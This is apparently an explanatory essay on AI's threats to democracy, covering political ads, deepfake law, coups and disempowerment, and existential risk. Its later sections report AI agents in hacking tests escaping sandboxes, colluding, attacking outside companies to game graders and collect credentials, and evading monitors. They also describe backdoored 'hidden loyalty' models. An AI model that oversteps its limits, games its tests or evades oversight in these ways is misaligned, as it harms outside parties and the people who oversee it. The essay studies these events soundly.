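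Some of the ads showed Democratic candidates alongside polarizing figures in their party, such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Such images can mislead voters even if they don't attribute false statements to anyone.

Neither these counts nor the persuasion experiments show whether AI changed the result of any race. The experiments measured opinions, voting intentions and actions such as signing petitions, but not actual votes. Comparing races with and without AI ads wouldn't be enough either, because campaigns tend to spend most where the race is close. Nearly all the ads also came from one side, so it would be hard to separate their effect from that party's fortunes that year. Without AI, much of the money might have gone to ordinary ads. Vargiu and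 Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, so AI ads would have to work much better than ordinary ones to change the result of a race that wasn't close.

### Fake crowds and real recordings

Swarms of fake accounts could get around the problem of exposure by going where people are already talking. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents working together could manipulate beliefs across whole populations by imitating how people behave in groups. They point out that AI can cheaply write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than those written by people.

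This is good evidence that someone could build a convincing swarm, but not that a swarm could swing an election. A swarm's posts would often be short, and the British experiments found written messages less persuasive than conversations. But a fake crowd can influence voters without winning an argument, by making them think that a candidate is unpopular or that everyone has already accepted a rumor. The chatbot experiments didn't test that kind of influence. Schroeder and colleagues say that the ultimate impact of swarms is not predetermined.

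Convincing AI forgeries, known as deepfakes, also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. A politician caught on video taking a bribe can claim the video is AI-generated, which gives loyal supporters a reason to ignore it. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Politicians can benefit from it as long as voters know deepfakes are possible, even if no one has made one of them. Warnings about deepfakes could therefore make the problem worse if they lead people to doubt everything. The liar's dividend is hard to measure because voters who ignore a true story might have done so anyway out of party loyalty.

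### Labels, bans and the courts

Labels are the mildest remedy, but they do little against a persuasive chatbot. According to Waldron, participants in both of the 2025 studies knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds. In their 2026 paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues report that research has not found that labels make AI-generated messages less persuasive. Participants in their own experiments could not reliably spot falsehoods either, and whether they felt lied to had almost no relationship to the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Teaching people about AI may work better, and Orchinik and Rand report some success with this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

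The case for labeling a fabricated video is stronger, because viewers may otherwise believe the event happened. But labels help only if most campaigns use them. When most AI videos carry no label, voters can't assume an unlabeled video is real, and a politician can still call a genuine recording fake.

California tried to go further. In September 2024, Governor Newsom signed AB 2839, which banned maliciously distributing "materially deceptive content" about elections in the 120 days before a vote and, in special cases, for 60 days afterward. Recipients could sue for damages, according to JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024). A companion law, AB 2655, required large social media platforms, near elections, to remove deceptive AI content about candidates when users reported it.

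Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris, challenged both laws, and the satirical site Babylon Bee and Musk's company X joined the fight. Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, struck down both in August 2025, but apparently for different reasons:

- AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban*. That ruling did not address free speech.
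- AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. Mendez wrote that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to serve it, as Bloomberg Law reports in *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). The law allowed satire only if the creator labeled it, so it forced people to speak as well as censoring them.

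The First Amendment ruling is harder to get around, because Congress could amend Section 230 but cannot override the Constitution with an ordinary law. American courts also give lies considerable protection. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that the Supreme Court struck down a ban on falsely claiming military honors in 2012, and that some lower courts have since rejected bans on lying in campaigns. To survive in court, a state law will probably need to be narrower than AB 2839. When Mendez first blocked that law in October 2024, another California law requiring candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their ads remained in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

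Passing AB 2839 faster would not have saved it. Newsom signed it seven weeks before the 2024 election, and Mendez blocked it 15 days later over its content. For AI ads and deepfakes, the evidence supports ordinary election law, specifically carefully drafted campaign disclosure rules that can survive in court and take effect before the 2028 election. The best objection is that nobody can rerun an election that a fake has swung, and a fraction of a percentage point can decide a close race. But the same is true of a false newspaper story or an illegal donation, and legislatures don't usually treat those as emergencies.

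Hidden persuasion by a chatbot company calls for quicker action, because a company can change its chatbot's instructions overnight. In May 2025, Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to notice, but a subtler change might not be. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors watch for chatbots that begin giving more politicized answers to the same questions. Auditors would find it harder to check what a chatbot tells users it has a lot of information about, and might need the company's cooperation or a law to do so. But they could start checking public chatbots now, without new legislation, by asking the same questions every week.

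## Could AI concentrate power in a few hands?

AI could do more lasting damage to democracy by making people's cooperation unnecessary than by influencing how they vote, because a company that uses its chatbot to sway voters still needs their votes.

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to jail the opposition needs police to make the arrests, clerks to do the paperwork and soldiers to face the crowds. Any of them can refuse, stall or call a newspaper. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament, but the elite troops they had chosen refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days. Employers also depend on workers, who can quit, strike or report a crime. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, whoever controlled it would no longer need those people to cooperate.

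This check often fails, and plenty of soldiers have fired on crowds. But even a brutal dictator has to keep many people loyal, which limits what he can do to them.

### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to a takeover.

A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, perhaps citing efficiency or a foreign threat. This would work only if the AI could do the jobs of the people who might refuse his orders, including those who use force. Courts, legislators and generals would also have to let the replacement go ahead while they could still stop it. Finally, the AI would have to follow illegal orders, either because its developers never trained it to refuse them or because the leader could have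 it retrained.

Someone inside an AI company could instead give its models a hidden loyalty. The models would behave normally until armies and ministries relied on them, then act for the person who had tampered with them. That person would need to alter the training without colleagues noticing, and the loyalty would have to survive testing and later training. Such tampering gets easier as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people watch the work and a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some evidence that hidden behavior can last. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and sabotaged code when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the habit. But a simple trigger is much easier to plant than a loyalty that can guide a model through a coup.

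Finally, a small group could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. Its lead would have to be large, and last long enough for the group to exploit it before a rival caught up or the government found out. Recursive self-improvement could produce such a lead. At the end of 2026, three American companies have public models of roughly similar strength, and the best freely downloadable Chinese models are some months behind, so no group appears to have such a lead yet. But the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell.

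This argument is about what could happen, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. It is weakest today on physical force, because frontier models can't replace riot police.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and several groups to have access to the strongest systems. An AI that obeys every order is ideal for a coup. But training AI to refuse may conflict with preventing loss of control, because an AI that decides for itself which orders are legal might wrongly disobey a legitimate government.

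### Losing power without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because these systems depend on people to function. Voting and consumer choice also help, but could become much weaker if that dependence ended.

About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Businesses sell people coffee because people have wages to buy it with. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and businesses would cater to whoever still had money. In a milder outcome, people would live comfortably on investments or government payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worst outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until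 people couldn't afford necessities.

Culture has so far depended on people to adopt it and pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could be. AI systems could come to write, spread and even consume most cultural content, and an idea could then thrive while doing great harm to humans.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil. Governments with oil money can ignore their citizens, and often do. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions, and many of the countries leading in AI also have elections and independent courts.

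Losses in one area can spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes the change seem normal, and then earn more. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but people then rely on the state for income while the state no longer needs their taxes. If it regulates AI-made culture to prevent manipulation, officials gain power over what everyone reads.

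None of this requires a hostile AI or a plot. Each business and ministry hands decisions to AI to avoid falling behind rivals that are doing the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers some ways to measure and slow the process, but no plan to stop it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), AI taking over tasks becomes an existential danger only when people permanently lose the means of reversing such changes.

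### Would everyone lose power?

Davidson is also a leading critic of this theory. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would still decide which culture to pay for. He finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power, since they could ask a truthful AI where things were heading and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that if AI does what its owners want, every human losing power is about a tenth as likely as a few people holding nearly all of it.

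The theory's defenders reply that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. Investments are only as safe as the state that enforces property rights. Today someone who loses their savings can go back to work, but they couldn't if nobody needed workers. The example of the king is weaker than it looks, though, because English monarchs lost much of their power in open conflict, through civil war and revolution.

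Most people end up powerless either way, so this dispute matters less for democracy than for the timing of a response. Davidson argues that work on coups is more urgent because a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and respond. That is reasonable as long as people keep the power to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose it.

Philosophers and sociologists have a different objection. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios include every feedback loop that makes things worse and none that makes them better. In them, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, although people usually resist technologies that threaten them.

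The November 2026 midterms support this criticism. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress. But people resisted by voting, in a country whose government still needs their taxes and labor. The result doesn't show whether resistance would work after that need was gone, which is a reason to put safeguards in place beforehand.

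### What governments already do with AI

The best evidence that AI helps rulers control people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman compared records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more new products, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

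Democracies use algorithms on their citizens too. Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* describes COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Some American courts consult it in sentencing and parole decisions, but its inner workings are proprietary. A defendant argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged the secrecy but ruled against him.

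In a Florida case from the same paper, police repeatedly visited residents whom software had flagged as likely criminals and cited them for offenses such as overgrown grass. A former officer told the Tampa Bay Times that the aim was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". A lawsuit ended the program in 2024.

Both American programs are much simpler than frontier AI, and human judges and officers made the final decisions. The programs are evidence of weak accountability, which falls short of concentrated power. But the Florida case shows how human involvement can act as a check, because the public learned what the police were trying to do from a former employee. If software had issued the citations as well as chosen the targets, there might have been no one to reveal it.

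### The industry's political money in 2026

AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and a dark-money group does so without naming its donors.

Much of the money went to two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and Anthropic gave millions to an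 associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

Sledge found from Federal Election Commission records that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Public First supported him and outspent Leading the Future, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the largest sum spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, from groups linked to Leading the Future, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan reports that she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

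By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every race in which their candidates were already sure to win, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Even Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

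This is good evidence that AI money couldn't determine who won the next Congress, but weaker evidence that it had no influence. A donor who backs a candidate who is sure to win doesn't change the election, but may get a friendlier hearing afterward. Other politicians may also have seen what Bores went through and decided to avoid the subject. And the industry could afford to spend far more, since its political donations are tiny compared with the hundreds of billions it is investing in AI. It is a little uncomfortable that both sides of a public argument over regulating AI got so much of their money from AI companies.

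Lobbying is steadier and gets less attention. According to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier level, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six months, though Meta also lobbies on social media and many other issues.

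### The danger of putting the state in charge

Government control of AI is an obvious way to stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, but it could concentrate power further, because a government already has an army, a police force and the power to tax. If it also took over the leading AI companies, the head of that government could gain both loyal AI and exclusive access to the strongest systems. A president with authoritarian ambitions would no longer have to win over or threaten several rival companies.

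Milder rules can also concentrate power. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) warned that licensing could leave only a few labs with the most dangerous systems, and whoever controlled those labs might hold excessive power. Disclosure rules and independent audits carry much less of this risk because they spread information instead of limiting who may build AI. Sanders's concern about unaccountable billionaires is therefore a better argument for audits than for a government takeover.

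In the Journal of Democracy, Bengio proposed a network of research labs in several democracies whose sole mission would be to develop safe AI that could defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money, but the labs would be independent nonprofits, because investors would push a company to put profit before safety and a government might use the technology against foreign rivals or domestic opponents. The labs would share discoveries with one another and keep the dangerous ones secret from everyone else. An umbrella organization would set common standards, and the rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one lab lost control of its AI, the others would have systems of similar strength.

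The network would help most by preventing exclusive access, since no lab could easily get far ahead of partners that saw its work. It might also help expose hidden loyalties, if labs tested each other's models. But a tampered model shared by one lab could compromise all the others. Secrecy is a bigger problem because voters and journalists couldn't see the research, which would leave democratic oversight to a small number of officials and inspectors with clearance.

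A lab's independence would also be hard to defend, because its buildings, electricity and staff are within reach of its host government. A leader willing to stage a coup would presumably be willing to break a lab's charter. The other labs could then balance his power abroad, but they couldn't do much for the citizens of his own country.

The labs would also need enough money to keep up with the richest companies in the world, because defensive AI has to be at least as capable as the AI it defends against. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI, started with about $30 million in donations. Governments could pay much more, but they would probably want more control in return. Countries outside the network, especially China, might not trust a group of democracies with superhuman AI to refrain from using it for military advantage. Even if the labs succeeded completely,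 gradual disempowerment could continue, because ordinary companies and ministries would still be replacing people with AI.

Bengio's plan is better than a single national project, but it would take years to carry out and wouldn't protect a country from its own government. Simpler protections could come sooner. Legislatures could forbid armies and police to use AI that answers to one person, and require outside tests for hidden loyalties before the state buys a system. The Stimson Center proposes that an identifiable official review every life-altering decision made with AI, and that federal agencies publish lists of the AI they use and explain how people can appeal. None of these measures requires anyone to stop developing AI. They will be easiest to enforce while an illegal order still needs human soldiers and officials to carry it out.

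## How strong is the evidence that AI threatens humanity?

A coup of the kind that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe needs AI that obeys its owner. The main argument that AI could kill or permanently disempower everyone starts from AI that doesn't. It has four steps:

1. People build AI agents that can outdo the best humans at things that bring power, such as hacking, research and strategy.
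2. Some of these agents end up with goals their makers didn't intend.
3. Power and survival help with almost any goal, so some of the agents try to gain power over people.
4. People fail to stop them and never regain control.

The best-known version of this argument comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asked how likely it was that every step would hold by 2070. Because the argument needs all of them, strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another. Other routes to disaster need fewer steps. Terrorists with a capable and obedient AI could cause one without the second and third steps, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to seek power.

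### How quickly is AI improving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. It also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. If that continued, the best time horizon would reach nearly seven working weeks by late 2027.

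METR's time-horizon estimates are rough. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, was about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, says she guessed in January that time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. Her January guess now looks about right, though METR changed the tasks in the meantime.

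The tasks also mostly involve software and have answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weak judgment could slow recursive self-improvement, because researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's results as if they showed AI was about to replace a large fraction of office workers.

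But AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, outsiders can't check these findings properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

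The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI speeds up research at one lab, so an error in that estimate would undermine much of the forecast.

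### Would a capable AI seek power?

Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they train AI with rewards that approximate it. In one experiment, an agent earned rewards when few dry tomatoes were visible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. An agent can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

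Thorstad (2026), a philosopher, accepts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such failures happen, but argues that they don't show that AI would disempower humanity. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve most goals.
- Many agents will therefore pursue some power.
- Many agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

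The argument depends on the last claim, but most of the support is for the first. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

The best-known mathematical argument comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 studied simple model worlds in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each. They shuffled a set of rewards among the states in every possible way and counted which actions were best most often, rather than asking what any particular agent would do. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. If the four rewards differ, there are 24 ways to assign them, and being off is best in only six. In the other 18, an agent that cares about the long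 run does better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, under most shufflings, an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. They conjectured that capable agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad has three objections. The first is that avoiding shutdown is a long way from taking over the world. The second is that an agent could keep its options open without taking over. The third is that training doesn't assign goals at random, just as a decently raised person doesn't prefer helping an old lady across the street by luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her.

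In his third objection, he replaces the single off state with a huge network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where an agent can count sheep forever but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so the same theorem implies that most shufflings favor going there. If the theorem predicts what real agents do, developers can easily fix the problem by adding a Dreamland. But if a smart agent would see that Dreamland is little different from being off, then counting states is a poor way to predict whether it would resist shutdown.

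These objections work well against the theorem, but less well against Carlsmith's argument. Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, while Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of them would. Thorstad also relies on the fact that language models understand morality far better than the tomato agent did. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, an example from Stuart Russell, and it refused for the right reasons. But a model can answer a hypothetical question correctly and act differently when trying to complete a task. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments for the danger have gaps, but he doesn't show that the danger is small.

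### What happened in OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on 898 hacking exercises, most of which its models had solved before. In each exercise, an agent had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, built a message board and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

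The agents were cheating on a test. Nearly all the exercises they discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading software to check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, partly to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the software didn't include.

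They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

This is the best real evidence so far for the second and third steps of the argument. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company. Some agents stopped their own exercises and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group, which is the kind of behavior Carlsmith's argument predicts. One wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorized, but continued. Another held back until a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

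Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The group was disorganized, and its members sometimes got in one another's way. Their power-seeking served the test and the group working on it, and they showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone.

METR staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra wrote that, compared with earlier hacks, the one they investigated felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Agents could complete a takeover by keeping hidden access to an AI company's computers, using it to influence the training of newer models, and gaining more control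 as the company handed them more of its work.

Cotra's percentage is an impression, and the remaining steps may be much harder. The agents would have to stay hidden from people looking for them, and eventually control things in the physical world. But staff didn't catch them very well this time. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant the team's discovery was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

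### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four incidents. Meta and Google then confirmed similar ones. All of the incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and were told they had no internet access.

| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database |
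| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal Anthropic research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped on recognizing they were real | Unauthorized access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorized access |
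| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a flaw in another company's systems | It altered the company's systems |
| Google's Gemini | Guessed or found passwords for three companies' systems, then stopped on recognizing they were real | Unauthorized access |

The Meta details come from the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), and the Google details from The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

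These cases are weaker evidence of a takeover risk than OpenAI's. Anthropic found that each of its incidents involved a single model that was working alone on its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it was doing. The company later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious. These cases are better evidence that models will do real damage to finish a task, which could be very dangerous in a more capable model even if it did not seek power.

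### Were these only faulty tests?

In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, an outside testing company, Irregular, had left internet access on by mistake. Meta said that its model hadn't escaped from anything or carried out a sophisticated attack. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thought the same lessons applied to Anthropic's disclosure. On this view, the incidents show that the companies need better test environments, but we learn little from them about whether AI will turn on us.

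Anthropic at first took a similar view. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so in July the company described the model's incidents as closer to operational failures. It then reran the model from various points in the test with different evidence each time. Clearer evidence that the targets were real hardly changed the model's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way toward the conclusion that let it continue.

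Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it wasn't authorized to. The research model stopped during the actual incident but continued in most reruns.

Some incidents happened without anyone leaving a connection open by mistake. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

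The faulty tests explain how most of the models reached real companies, but we still need to explain why the models attacked them.

A better reason for calm is that the companies had switched off many of their usual protections to see what the models could do. When OpenAI restored ChatGPT's normal instructions and software in a later test, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. So these incidents are weak evidence of what a customer's chatbot is likely to do. But they are relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, because companies run their newest models internally first, sometimes with fewer protections.

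A monitor can also fail in the same way as the model it watches. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the companies hadn't been watching such tests in real time. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

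Newer models aren't consistently safer. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

### People who use AI to do harm

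An AI that is good at crime can help criminals even if it has no strange goals of its own. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest network in every completed run, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That network had stronger security, and its builders hadn't deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never beaten it.

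GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. A real company with a good security team would be harder to attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39% of the time on the company's hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

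Safeguards also don't protect anyone from a model that people can download and modify. AISI found that such models once trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on hacking tasks and that the gap has since narrowed, but it cautioned that this might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. Criminals are already using AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports a case in which attackers used them to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours.

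This is strong evidence that AI can help people do expensive damage. Hacking alone probably wouldn't cause human extinction, although an attack on hospitals or power grids could kill many people. An engineered disease could cause mass death more directly, but the evidence that AI can help people create one is weaker.

The best experiment is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, from February 2026. Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed a core set of tasks. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, which were far less capable than those of late 2026, and it didn't measure how much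 AI would help a trained biologist. So although the trial is good evidence that older chatbots didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, it is weak evidence that current ones are safe.

### What odds do experts give?

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

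These answers are very imprecise. The median rose to 10% when the question was specifically about extinction or disempowerment because humans couldn't control AI. That can't be more likely than AI causing extinction or disempowerment in general, because losing control is only one way it could happen. Different people answered each version, and mentioning loss of control probably made disaster easier to imagine.

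Estimates of the risk also depend on which experts are asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The specialists know more about AI, but people who fear a technology are more likely to specialize in its dangers. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that are settled within a few years, and that experience may not help much in predicting extinction by 2100.

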